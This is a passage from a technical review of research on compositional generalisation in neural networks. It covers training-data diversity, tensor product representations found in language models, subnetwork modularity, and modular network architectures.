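In language, variety can mean more words or more ways of building phrases. Moisio and colleagues define type diversity as the number of different rules, or constructors, that build phrases of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases built by the same constructor, while "a cat on a mat" needs a different one. Replacing "cat" with "dog" adds a new noun but no new way to build a noun phrase.

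By this measure, the original COGS data are very lopsided. They have about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: simple ones, names, and noun phrases containing a preposition, which appear only as objects. The data therefore give a network plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little that noun phrases are. This could explain why lexical generalisation looked so much easier than structural generalisation.

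To test this, Moisio and colleagues enlarged the COGS training set step by step. The test was always on prepositional phrases in subjects, and each row below keeps all the additions above it:

| Training data | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original kinds of sentence, more examples | Mary saw a cat on a mat. | 1.7 |
| Phrases such as "eating a bone", in subjects | A dog eating a bone saw a cat on a mat. | 6.2 |
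| The same kind of phrase in objects | A dog eating a bone saw a cat chasing a mouse. | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | A big dog eating a bone saw a cat. | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses | A big dog saw a mouse that walked. | 55.4 |
| Plurals | Big dogs saw cats. | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | Big dogs see cats. | 73.3 |
| Two made-up kinds of noun phrase | Big dogs a1 a bone see cats. | 92.4 |

The first row is a control for size, because each addition made the training set larger. Moisio and colleagues swapped words in the original set's sentences to enlarge it by 60 per cent, to the size of the largest version. Accuracy went from 2.1 to 1.7 per cent, so the extra sentences alone did not improve accuracy.

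Verb tenses are a second control, because they add variety to the data but not to the noun phrases. They gave a gain of four points, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 10 to 18 points between runs in that part of the table. This variation also makes the individual steps uncertain, but the overall rise is far too large to be noise.

The made-up phrases consist of a noun, a linking word and another noun, just like "cat on a mat", although their logical forms use different labels. This similarity to the test phrases may account for some of the final jump, but it is a less likely explanation for the gains from adjectives and plurals, which look nothing like prepositional phrases.

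### Words and structures on equal terms

COGS test cases differ from one another in too many ways to compare lexical and structural generalisation directly. Moisio and colleagues therefore generated 120 versions of the SCAN training set, nearly all of about the same size. Three items appeared in training only in a simple form: the verb "jump", the construction "opposite", and a made-up command that puts three verb phrases in a new order. The test used these items in longer commands.

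The versions differed in how many other items of each type they contained. Some had up to 90 invented verbs. Others had up to 90 new ways of combining a verb with a direction, such as "walk avaa left", which means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. There were up to 16 extra commands for reordering verb phrases.

For all three types, accuracy rose from 0–3 per cent to 60–90 per cent as the type became more diverse. Generalising to "jump" was no easier than generalising to the two structures. With 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" reached 93 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for Lake and Baroni's best network on their similar test.

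Variety in other parts of the data helped in some cases and hurt in others. Adding 90 verb-phrase constructions raised accuracy on "jump" from 3 to 14 per cent when the data included ten extra verbs, but lowered it from 93 to 76 per cent when the data included 90 extra verbs. The training set stayed the same size, so each new construction left fewer examples of everything else.

These results conflict with the claim by Keysers and colleagues that high compound divergence, a large difference between the combinations in training and test, makes composition hard. In the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence (correlations of 0.89 to 0.96).

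The conflict arises because compound divergence increases both when training contains extra compounds, which can help the network, and when it lacks compounds that the test uses, which makes the test harder. Suppose the training and test sets start with the same compounds in the same proportions, so the divergence is 0. Replacing half of the training set with compounds that the test never uses halves every old compound's share and raises the divergence to 1 − 0.5^0.1, or 0.07. Replacing half of the test set instead with compounds missing from training raises the divergence to 0.46, as in the earlier example.

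Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of difficulty. Their results support this but do not overturn Keysers and colleagues' original finding for splits like those in CFQ, which keep the atoms in training and test nearly the same. Adding invented verbs and constructions makes the atoms differ as well as the compounds.

SLOG shows the effect of type diversity on a wider range of structures. On 13 of its 17 cases, a richer training set and a simpler notation raised average accuracy from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from more varied noun phrases, but it varied greatly between cases. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 80 per cent on one case with clauses embedded in the middle of others, but reached only 1.8 per cent on relative clauses in subjects.

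Some of the gains on SLOG depended on how different kinds of variety interact. Adding new verb tenses to the training data helped with questions such as "What did Liam notice that Benjamin ate?", especially when the noun phrases were also more varied. When every sentence is in the past tense, a network gains little from learning which verb a tense label belongs to. After the new tenses were added, the share of errors on these questions caused only by attaching labels to the wrong person, thing or event fell from 22.9 to 2.6 per cent. A count of constructors does not capture such effects. Even the most diverse training sets left accuracy below 100 per cent.

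### More pictures or more combinations

Image datasets allow an even simpler comparison, because a researcher can add pictures without adding new combinations of properties. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of a picture, such as its colour and shape. If each property has *n* values, there are *n*² combinations, and the training set includes *k* of them for each value.

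When each property has three values and training includes two combinations for each value, only three of the nine combinations are new in the test. A standard residual network was right almost every time on familiar combinations, but on new combinations its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78 per cent. Accuracy usually fell much less for one of the two properties than for the other, as if the network had learned to recognise the easier property and used it to predict the harder one.

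Uselis and colleagues then kept three values and one combination for each, and made the training set four times larger. Accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80 per cent. The test is severe because, with one combination for each value, every red object might be a square and every square red. A network that used colour to name the shape would then make no mistakes in training, however many pictures it saw. The result shows that more pictures cannot make up for missing combinations, but it doesn't rule out that they help once the training set includes more combinations.

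Uselis and colleagues found that training on more combinations improved accuracy, both when they added values without adding pictures and when they kept the values fixed and added combinations. When training covered less than 10 per cent of the combinations, accuracy on new ones was no better than guessing. At 25 to 75 per cent coverage it was about 60 to 80 per cent, and above 75 per cent coverage it passed 90 per cent on most datasets. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

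Such coverage is hard to get from ordinary pictures. Uselis and colleagues looked for adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and found that most never occurred. Even plausible pairs such as "melted apple" were rare or absent.

### When two combinations are enough

A network needs far fewer combinations if its internal features already add up, so that the vector for a red square is a vector for red plus a vector for square. Suppose training includes a red square, a red circle, a blue circle, a blue triangle, a green triangle and a green square. The vector for a red triangle, which is missing, is then

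`red circle − blue circle + blue triangle`

The two circles cancel, and so do the two blues, which leaves red plus triangle. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations for each value are enough to find all the others this way. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would determine the remaining 80.

In the proof, the combinations form a single ring, as in the example. Two combinations per value would not be enough if red and blue appeared only as squares and circles, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars. No chain of additions and subtractions would then produce a red triangle, for much the same reason that A with C was undetermined in the hyperteacher example. The proof also assumes that the vectors for different values are independent enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart.

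The more important assumption is that the features already combine by addition. In networks trained from scratch, features came close to this only when the training data covered more than about three quarters of the combinations. The theorem therefore describes how little data a network needs once it has learned suitable features, without counting the data needed to learn them.

Uselis and colleagues tested several pretrained networks, including CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. When the training data showed each value of a property in two combinations, the best network exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on some properties in every dataset, but no network did so on all properties. CLIP was best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' features all improved with more combinations, so pretraining reduced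 but did not remove the need for varied data.

### Making the missing combinations

Another approach is to create new combinations automatically. Moisio and colleagues describe GECA, a method Jacob Andreas published in 2020. It looks for fragments that appear in the same surroundings and treats them as interchangeable. For example, if the training data have "walk left twice", "run left twice" and "run around right", the method could add "walk around right" with the matching answer.

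GECA resembles the swapping that Chang and colleagues studied and has the same risk of relying on chance matches, but a program does the swapping before training. It also swaps only fragments of one or two words, so it cannot identify both "a cat" and "a cat on a mat" as noun phrases. Later methods added made-up verbs or swapped whole phrases.

Augmentation can greatly improve benchmark scores, but it makes them harder to interpret. If the augmentation program happens to generate the test examples, the network no longer has to generalise to them. Moisio and colleagues argue that several of the methods that swap whole phrases worked mainly in this way. That is no drawback for someone who just wants a working system, but it means that the program does the composing rather than the network.

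### Code in pretraining

Much of the variety in large language models' training comes from data unrelated to the test. Computer code is a promising source because programs combine the same functions and variables in many different ways. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) trained transformers with 374 million parameters on different mixtures of code and English text, then fine-tuned them on tests of composition.

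In one series, code replaced text, so every model trained on a total of 132 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other, code was added to 132 billion tokens of text. Each of these larger mixtures had a comparison model that trained on the same total amount of text alone, to separate the effect of code from the effect of more data.

Code helped most on the structural cases of COGS-vf, a version of COGS with a simpler notation. From no code to all code, the best-fitting line rose by 14.7 percentage points when code replaced text and by 16.5 points when code was added to the text. The second figure is an extrapolation, because those mixtures were at most half code. Over the range tested, the line rose by about 8 points. Models with added code also did better than the text-only models on these cases, so the gain did not come from more data alone.

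Petty and colleagues found that training on code made little difference to whether the brackets in the models' answers balanced. They concluded that the models had become better at deciding which words fill which roles, rather than simply at writing well-formed answers, although balanced brackets are only a rough measure of whether an answer is well formed.

On the structural cases in the original COGS notation, accuracy stayed near zero whatever the mix of code and text. Training on code hurt performance when the answer had to be in English. In one test, models had to turn sentences such as "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" into the passive. Accuracy fell as the share of code rose, even when the amount of text stayed the same, and models that received extra text instead of code did better.

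## Do networks hold separable parts inside?

To understand "cats chase dogs", a network has to keep track of which word fills which role. If it represented a sentence by adding up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, because order doesn't affect a sum. Cognitive scientists call the task of tying each item to its role the binding problem.

A network could avoid the mix-up by having one vector for "cats" as a subject and another for "cats" as an object. But it would then need a separate vector for every word in every position, and learning "hedgehog" as a subject would not help it with "hedgehog" as an object.

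### Binding words to roles

Smolensky proposed tensor product representations as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They represent each pairing of a filler, such as the word "cats", with a role, such as subject, by combining two reusable vectors, one for the filler and one for the role. The tensor product of the two vectors is a table of every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. The sum of the tables for all the pairings in a sentence represents the sentence.

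For a small example, leave out the verb and let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). Each table has two rows, written here in brackets:

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | cats: (1, 1), (2, 2) | dogs: (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Object | dogs: (3, −3), (1, −1) | cats: (1, −1), (2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2), (3, 1) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

Adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both sentences, but the sums of the tables differ, and the words can be recovered from them. The subject of the first sentence is found by multiplying each row of its sum by the subject vector, entry by entry, then adding the products in each row and halving the total. The first row gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. The same steps with the object vector give (3, 1), the vector for dogs. Exact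 recovery is possible whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

### Replacing a network's code with a formula

Nobody designs these codes into ordinary networks, but training might produce something equivalent. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with a method called DISCOVER. They assumed that a network's vector for a list or sentence has the form

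`W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...) + b`

where each *f* is a filler, each *r* is its role and ⊗ is the tensor product. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, since a network has no reason to arrange its numbers as neatly as the example does.

McCoy and colleagues trained one of their networks to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector, and its decoder produces the answer from that vector. After training, they chose a set of possible roles, such as first, second and third, and adjusted the filler and role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors were as close as possible to the encoder's. They then gave the decoder the formula's vectors instead and counted how often it still produced the whole answer correctly.

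They did this for four kinds of network on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. The best roles gave each letter's position counted from both ends. With these, the decoders' average accuracy was 97.3 per cent in the worst of the twelve cases and above 99 per cent in the rest. Giving every letter the same role worked badly, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which can ignore the original order. A scheme that defined a letter's role by its two neighbours did worse despite having 729 roles to adjust instead of 21, so the good fit does not come merely from having many adjustable numbers.

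A good fit shows that the formula captures everything the decoder needs, but not exactly which roles the network uses. A formula based on positions counted from both ends can also fit a network that counts only from the left.

### Seven language models

A language model has a vector for each token at every layer, so it is less obvious where to look for the representation of a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop's vector would summarise the sentence before it. They tested seven models with between about 1.5 and 27 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector. It reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, and usually more than half of the complex sentences word for word.

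The formula could replace the full stop's vector in all seven models. Using the roles of subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy for simple sentences. For complex sentences, word positions worked much better than grammatical roles, so these vectors seem to encode mainly word order.

With complex sentences, the decoder did better on the formula's vectors than on the real ones it had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy was 96 per cent with the formula's vectors and 71 per cent with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has an imperfect version of a symbolic code, and that the formula removes the imperfections. This supports a position between the two sides of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, in which networks approximate a system of symbols without implementing one exactly. The comparison is somewhat uneven, however,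 because the formula receives the correct words and positions directly, while the model may have lost some of them by the time it reaches the full stop.

The decoder was also a new network, so its success does not show that the language models themselves use the code. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS by replacing the vectors of the task input at every layer and letting the model produce its own answers. The six tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy on all six.

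### Moving a word to another role

Because the formula is a sum, one can change a sentence by subtracting one pairing and adding another. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added it as an adjective describing the subject. When asked to put the sentence into the present tense, GPT-OSS then answered as if the economists were the polite ones. Such moves succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause, which can also change a verb from singular to plural, worked in 96 per cent of cases.

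Other edits changed a filler and kept its role. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this worked 98 per cent of the time. Across all 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90 per cent. These are the strongest results in the study, because they show that the model's answers depend on the parts that the formula identifies.

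McCoy and colleagues found that a word's role was less localised than its identity, or filler. They could change a filler almost as well by editing only the vector at that word as by also editing the vectors of later words, but changing a role worked much less well without the later edits.

### Why such codes can coexist with poor generalisation

The formula might still have used an unrelated code for each pairing. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out when they fitted it, for instance by excluding every list with C in third place, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the codes were unrelated, a decoder could only place the leftover letters at random, which would be right once in six tries for three letters and once in 720 for six. The formula did much better than this for every network except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the standard transformer on the alternating-letters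 task.

This does not contradict the many failures on new combinations, such as the "hedgehog" cases in COGS, because the missing pairings were new only to the formula. The networks had trained without that restriction, so they had many chances to learn suitable vectors for those pairings.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional codes only for combinations in their training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early program that learned one vector per word. Its vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", came close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had been absent from the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. Similarly, a network that has never seen "hedgehog" as an object might not have a compositional code for that combination.

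This explanation is plausible but untested in more complex networks. One could test it by training a network that never sees "hedgehog" as an object, fitting the formula to everything else, and comparing the vector the formula predicts with the one the network produces.

### Reading the parts from a network's activity

Redhardt and colleagues could compare success with failure in networks they trained on some combinations of modules and tested on others. They trained a linear readout, which computes weighted sums of a layer's activity, to recover the strength of each module in the current task. Linear decodability is how well the readout recovers these strengths.

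The table gives results for networks that succeeded, with 16 modules and up to three per task. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a score below zero means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

| Task description | Parts read from the description | Parts read from the third layer | Answers on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sentence naming the modules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
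| List scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last two rows, a linear readout recovers the parts poorly from the description but well from the third layer. The networks had therefore learned to convert the descriptions into a simpler form, although the loss did not explicitly require this.

Redhardt and colleagues proved that success and decodability must be connected to some degree. Suppose a network gives the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and any two tasks have the same correct answer on fewer than 80 per cent of inputs. At most a tenth of the tasks can then have error rates of 10 per cent or more. On each of the others, the network's answers match the correct task on over 90 per cent of inputs. They cannot also match a second task that often, because the two tasks would then agree on over 80 per cent of inputs.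 One could therefore identify at least nine tasks in ten from the network's answers alone.

That proof allows the decoder to be arbitrarily complex and does not cover the hidden layers. The evidence that a simple linear readout is enough comes from experiments. Across different amounts of data, network sizes and kinds of description, networks whose parts were more decodable also did better on new tasks. In the networks that failed despite receiving the plain list of strengths, a readout from the deeper layers no longer recovered the list.

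Redhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in four diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The prompts asked for several familiar concepts in one scene, and a vision-language model judged the results. The diffusion models succeeded more often on kinds of prompt whose parts were easier to read from their activity. However, the same kinds of prompt tended to be hard for all four models, so something about the prompts could have lowered both readability and success. Redhardt and colleagues did not edit the activity to test whether clearer parts would have produced better images.

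### Separate weights for separate jobs

Another way to look for parts is to test whether different weights do different jobs. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network's weights, gave each one an on/off switch, and trained the switches on part of the task, with a penalty for leaving weights on. The weights that stay on form a subnetwork that can do that part on its own.

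Networks that learned both addition and multiplication used largely separate weights for the two in their hidden layers. But when a network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, from separate inputs, it learned addition twice. Removing the weights for the first sum from an LSTM cut its accuracy on that sum from 100 to 2 per cent and left its accuracy on the second at 100 per cent. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing the same weights for both sums is difficult because the network would have to bring data to them from different places. In a standard network, the weights that move data also transform it, so the network could share the addition weights only if both pairs of numbers reached them in the same form.

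Csordás and colleagues also trained networks on SCAN commands of every kind, including longer ones with "jump". They then trained the switches on the "jump" split, where "jump" appears only on its own. The remaining subnetwork failed on longer commands with "jump", even though the full network could handle them. In an LSTM, the switches had removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP. The researchers concluded that the network had used special weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. This is reasonable evidence, but the penalty also favours handling the restricted commands with as few weights as possible, and the full network may handle them differently.

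*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) found more separation within single tasks. The networks had to pick the odd one out of four pictures, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. A subnetwork trained to detect "inside" was often poor at detecting "touching", and removing it often damaged the network's ability to detect "inside" more than its ability to detect "touching". Experiments on grammatical agreement gave similar results, more consistently when the language network was pretrained.

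The separation did not appear in every case. One network that combined "touching" with the number of shapes had a compact subnetwork for "touching", but the part for number was spread out. Some of the patterns were also no clearer than those in networks with random weights.

Lepori and colleagues' findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a network can have separate weights for two steps of a task and still be unable to reuse either step elsewhere. Lepori and colleagues left the connection with compositional generalisation for later work.

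Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, examined that connection directly. They trained transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical forms. In training, prepositional phrases attached only to direct objects. In the test, they attached to indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", or to subjects. The scores are percentages:

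| Task and new position | Whole network | Best subnetwork found |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47 | 91 |
| Logical forms, indirect object | 55 | 91 |
| Translation, subject | 0 | 57 |
| Logical forms, subject | 0 | 12 |

The subnetworks contain no new weights, so the original networks had learned more than their answers showed. But Kumon and Yanaka trained the switches on sentences with the new structures, which those networks had never seen. Some of the improvement may come from this training, because choosing which weights to remove is itself a form of learning.

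The better subnetworks were also not fully compositional. Kumon and Yanaka erased the information about which phrases modify indirect objects, which a compositional solution would need. The subnetworks for indirect objects became less accurate but still got many sentences right, so they must have handled some of them without that information. Erasing the information about which phrases modify direct objects improved accuracy on subjects, perhaps because the subnetwork had tied such phrases too closely to the position where it first learned them.

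### Joining subnetworks by hand

If a network's parts are separate, a researcher might be able to join them. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports that subnetworks for ten string operations could be combined in a transformer by simple set operations, such as keeping every weight or unit that belongs to either of two subnetworks. *CircuitTree* (2026) extends the idea to speech, starting with a network that recognises the individual sounds of English. The combined subnetworks recognise syllables with 64.8 per cent accuracy, slightly less than the 66.0 per cent achieved by running them separately.

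Training can also make the parts easier to separate. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once. They added a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Without the penalty, the subnetwork for each function was large and computed it incompletely. With a strong enough penalty, the subnetworks were compact and almost as accurate as the whole network, and the deepest layers became the most specialised.

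Shi and colleagues then connected the extracted parts to compute a(a + b) without further training. But the original network had already learned that function, so the combination was not new to it. The three studies are good evidence that some parts are reusable. In each one, however, the researchers decided which parts to join, whereas a network that composes has to select and connect its parts itself.

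### Predicting errors from overlapping parts

Even if a network represents every part, their representations may interfere. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving some features overlapping directions. Suppose "jump" has the direction (1, 0) and "twice" has (0.6, 0.8). When both are present, the sum is (1.6, 0.8), and a decoder that measures "jump" by the first number gets 1.6 instead of 1. A better decoder could correct for the overlap, but the correction becomes more sensitive to noise as the directions get closer.

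Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this idea to predict which combinations a model will get wrong, in work that Harvard's Kempner Institute presented in November 2026. They estimate a direction, or several, for each concept from examples in which it appears without the combination of interest. For *n* directions *a*, their measure of interference is the largest value, over all choices of *i*, of

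`(1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|`

where the sum covers every other direction *j*. The cosine in the example is 0.6, so the interference is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. Directions at right angles would give 0.

They first trained small transformers on 4 to 80 per cent of the distinct SCAN commands. Within each network, except those that got almost everything wrong or almost everything right, commands with more interference were more likely to produce errors. Differences in command length and in how often words had occurred together did not explain this.

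They then tested language models on questions that join two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts separately, and measured interference as the overlap between the model's vectors for those facts. When they grouped the questions by interference, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.86. Correlations between group averages are usually stronger than those between single questions, but the measure also identified individual errors better than its baseline did. OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similar results.

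In another test, Lu and colleagues compared the vector for a fact in English with the directions typical of another language. The overlap helped predict whether the model would get the fact right in that language. They report one exception, Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B, perhaps because the model learned many facts directly in Chinese and doesn't need to go through English.

The predictions do not require the model to answer the combined questions first, so a developer could use them to decide which tests to write. However, Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to measure. They also did not test whether changing the angles would remove the errors, so the overlap may be a sign of some other difficulty.

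### From representation to behaviour

Separable parts do not guarantee correct answers. Lepori and colleagues give the example of a system with distinct representations of colour and shape that still calls a blue circle red, because it assumes from the start that blue is very rare.

A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without a detectable answer to the first step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) translated the activity in each layer of Llama 3 3B into the words it most resembled. When the model gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually did not appear. Across tasks, how clearly the intermediate answer appeared accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

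A readout can therefore show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Edits such as moving "polite" can show that the network uses it, at least for sentences like those in the experiment. The network still has to be tested on combinations that were missing from its training, because its internal code may be orderly only for inputs like those it was trained on.

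## Does building modules into a network help?

A designer can divide a network into modules before training, rather than search for separable parts afterwards. The designer gives each module its own job or its own share of the input, hoping it will learn one reusable part of the task. This works very well when the designer knows how the task divides and builds the network to match, but much of the gain often disappears when training has to find the division.

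### A different network for each question

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a system that answers questions about pictures by assembling a new network for each question from a shared stock of network modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the assembled network works in four steps:

1. Two "attend" modules each produce a map of the picture. One map is bright where there is something red, and the other is bright where there is a circle.
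2. A "re-attend" module for "above" shifts the bright area of the circle map upwards.
3. A "combine" module keeps the places that are bright in both maps.
4. A "measure" module checks whether anything bright is left and outputs yes or no.

The module for "red" has to learn to find red things. It starts with random weights, and its label only determines which questions use it. Since it has the same weights in all of those questions, detecting red is the easiest way for it to be useful in every one.

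Hand-written rules, rather than training, determine the layout, meaning the choice of network modules and the connections between them. The rules use an existing parser's analysis of the question's grammar.

Andreas and colleagues tested the system on SHAPES, a dataset of 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes. It scored 90.6 per cent, while a network that read the question with an LSTM scored 65.3 per cent, barely better than always giving the more common answer (63.0 per cent). When they trained the system without the questions that need six modules, it still got 89.7 per cent of those questions right.

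The gain was much smaller on ordinary photographs. On a large dataset called VQA, the system scored 55.1 per cent and the best earlier network 54.1. The system also relied on an LSTM that read the whole question. Without the LSTM, accuracy on the development set fell from 54.8 to 42.7 per cent. Most VQA questions require little composition, and the parser made mistakes on complicated ones. For example, it reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to a query about whether the people are "likely".

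### How much depends on the layout

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) designed a task called SQOOP to find out where the advantage comes from. Each picture contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 objects and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions.

In the hardest version, each object has only one partner in the training questions where it comes first. For example, every training question that starts with A might be about A and K. Training covers 144 questions, each with about 7,000 different pictures, and the test uses the other 4,896 questions.

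Bahdanau and colleagues built networks from three modules, one for each of the two object words and one for the relation, and connected them in different ways. In the tree layout, the two object modules process the picture separately and the relation module receives both results. In the chain layout, the picture goes through the first object module, then the second, then the relation module.

The tree was almost perfect even in the hardest version, but the chain did little better than guessing. The chain could answer all the questions when all of them were in its training set, so it was capable of the task. MAC and FiLM, two general-purpose networks for questions about pictures, got 14 and 35 per cent of the test questions wrong. A modular network with the wrong layout can therefore do worse than an undivided one. One likely reason is that the second object module in a chain works on the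 output of the first, so what it learns about K can depend on A having come before.

Next, Bahdanau and colleagues let training choose between the tree and the chain. They gave the tree a starting probability, which training could then adjust, and tried two designs of network module, called Residual and Find. These are the results for the hardest version:

| Design | Tree probability at start | Tree probability at end | Errors (%) |
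|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4 |

Networks that started with a low probability of using the tree layout never found it, because the chain layout also fits the training data. Even a starting probability of 0.1 is higher than one would expect in a realistic task, which would have an enormous number of possible layouts instead of two.

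In another experiment, the tree was fixed, but training determined which words each network module attended to. When each object had one partner in the training data, the networks got 27 per cent of the test questions wrong on average, and the successful networks were those whose two object modules focused on different object words. With two partners, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect, compared with one in ten for MAC. A tree can therefore keep its advantage when the modules have to learn which words to attend to, if the training data are slightly more varied.

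*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) points out that module networks and general-purpose networks cannot be compared directly, because the module networks receive the best layout in advance. Their high scores show how much a correct layout helps, but a complete system would also have to find that layout.

### Restricting what each network module can read

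If success depends on each network module attending to its own word, a designer could hide the other words from it. Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, tried this with four successive calls to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The model's original weights stayed frozen, and all the calls shared a small set of added trainable weights.

The first call reads a starting number. Each later call has one instruction, such as "compute 5 times the input plus 6, wrapping around at 17", and passes two vectors to the next call. If the start is 2 and the functions are 5*x* + 6, 5*x* + 6 and 3*x* + 12, the correct values are 16, 1 and 15. Training rewards only the final answer, so the system has to learn what to put in the vectors.

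In the masked version, each call can read only its own instruction, the general question and the vectors from the previous call. In the unmasked version, each call can read all the instructions. Marincat trained ten matched pairs of systems, and in nine of them the masked system scored at least 20 percentage points higher on new sequences of both two and three functions. The study still failed the test Marincat had set in advance, because the masked systems' median accuracy on three functions was 69.9 per cent and the test required at least 70. One unmasked system reached 84 per cent, so masking is not strictly necessary.

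A follow-up, Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, used twelve new functions and sixty systems, and passed its main test. None of the test sequences computed the same overall function as a sequence in training, so composition equivalence could not have raised the scores. The table gives median accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score about 6:

| What each call could read | Two functions | Three functions | Systems above 70% on both |
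|---|---|---|---|
| Its own instruction | 100 | 100 | 12 of 12 |
| Its own instruction, labelled as its own | 100 | 100 | 12 of 12 |
| All instructions | 12 | 8 | 0 of 12 |
| All instructions, with its own labelled | 15 | 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Its own instruction and irrelevant filler text | 94 | 95 | 7 of 12 |

Of the 24 unmasked systems, 15 fitted their training sequences but scored below 20 per cent on new ones. A call that receives the whole sequence can help the system memorise an answer for it, and masking prevents this.

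The masked systems also passed on the right intermediate values. Marincat took the vectors from one problem and inserted them into another. The answer stayed the same if both problems had reached the same value, and otherwise changed to the answer the new value should produce. This held for every case tested in the 18 masked systems Marincat examined.

It is less clear why masking helps. Masking hides the other instructions, but it also shows each call which instruction to carry out. The labels were meant to separate these effects, but none of the unmasked systems learned to follow them. The results with filler text suggest that hiding the other instructions matters, although five of the twelve systems failed with it and the filler was easy to tell apart from a real instruction. Marincat treats that comparison as inconclusive. Marincat also saw results before all sixty systems had finished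 training, contrary to the plan, but reports making no changes to the design as a result.

A chain works here but not on SQOOP because here each function acts on the result of the previous one. The researchers in both studies knew the structure of their task. Marincat decided which instruction belonged to which call, and no experiment tested whether a system could learn where to put the boundaries.

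### Separate paths for colour and shape

In image recognition, a designer might know the relevant properties, such as size, shape and colour, without knowing how to detect them. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 networks to name such properties in six image datasets. They varied how much the test images had in common with the training images. In the hardest test of new combinations, some images shared only one property with any training image.

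Almost every network was perfect on familiar combinations, and accuracy usually fell as the test pictures shared fewer properties with the training set. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, generally did worse than those trained from scratch.

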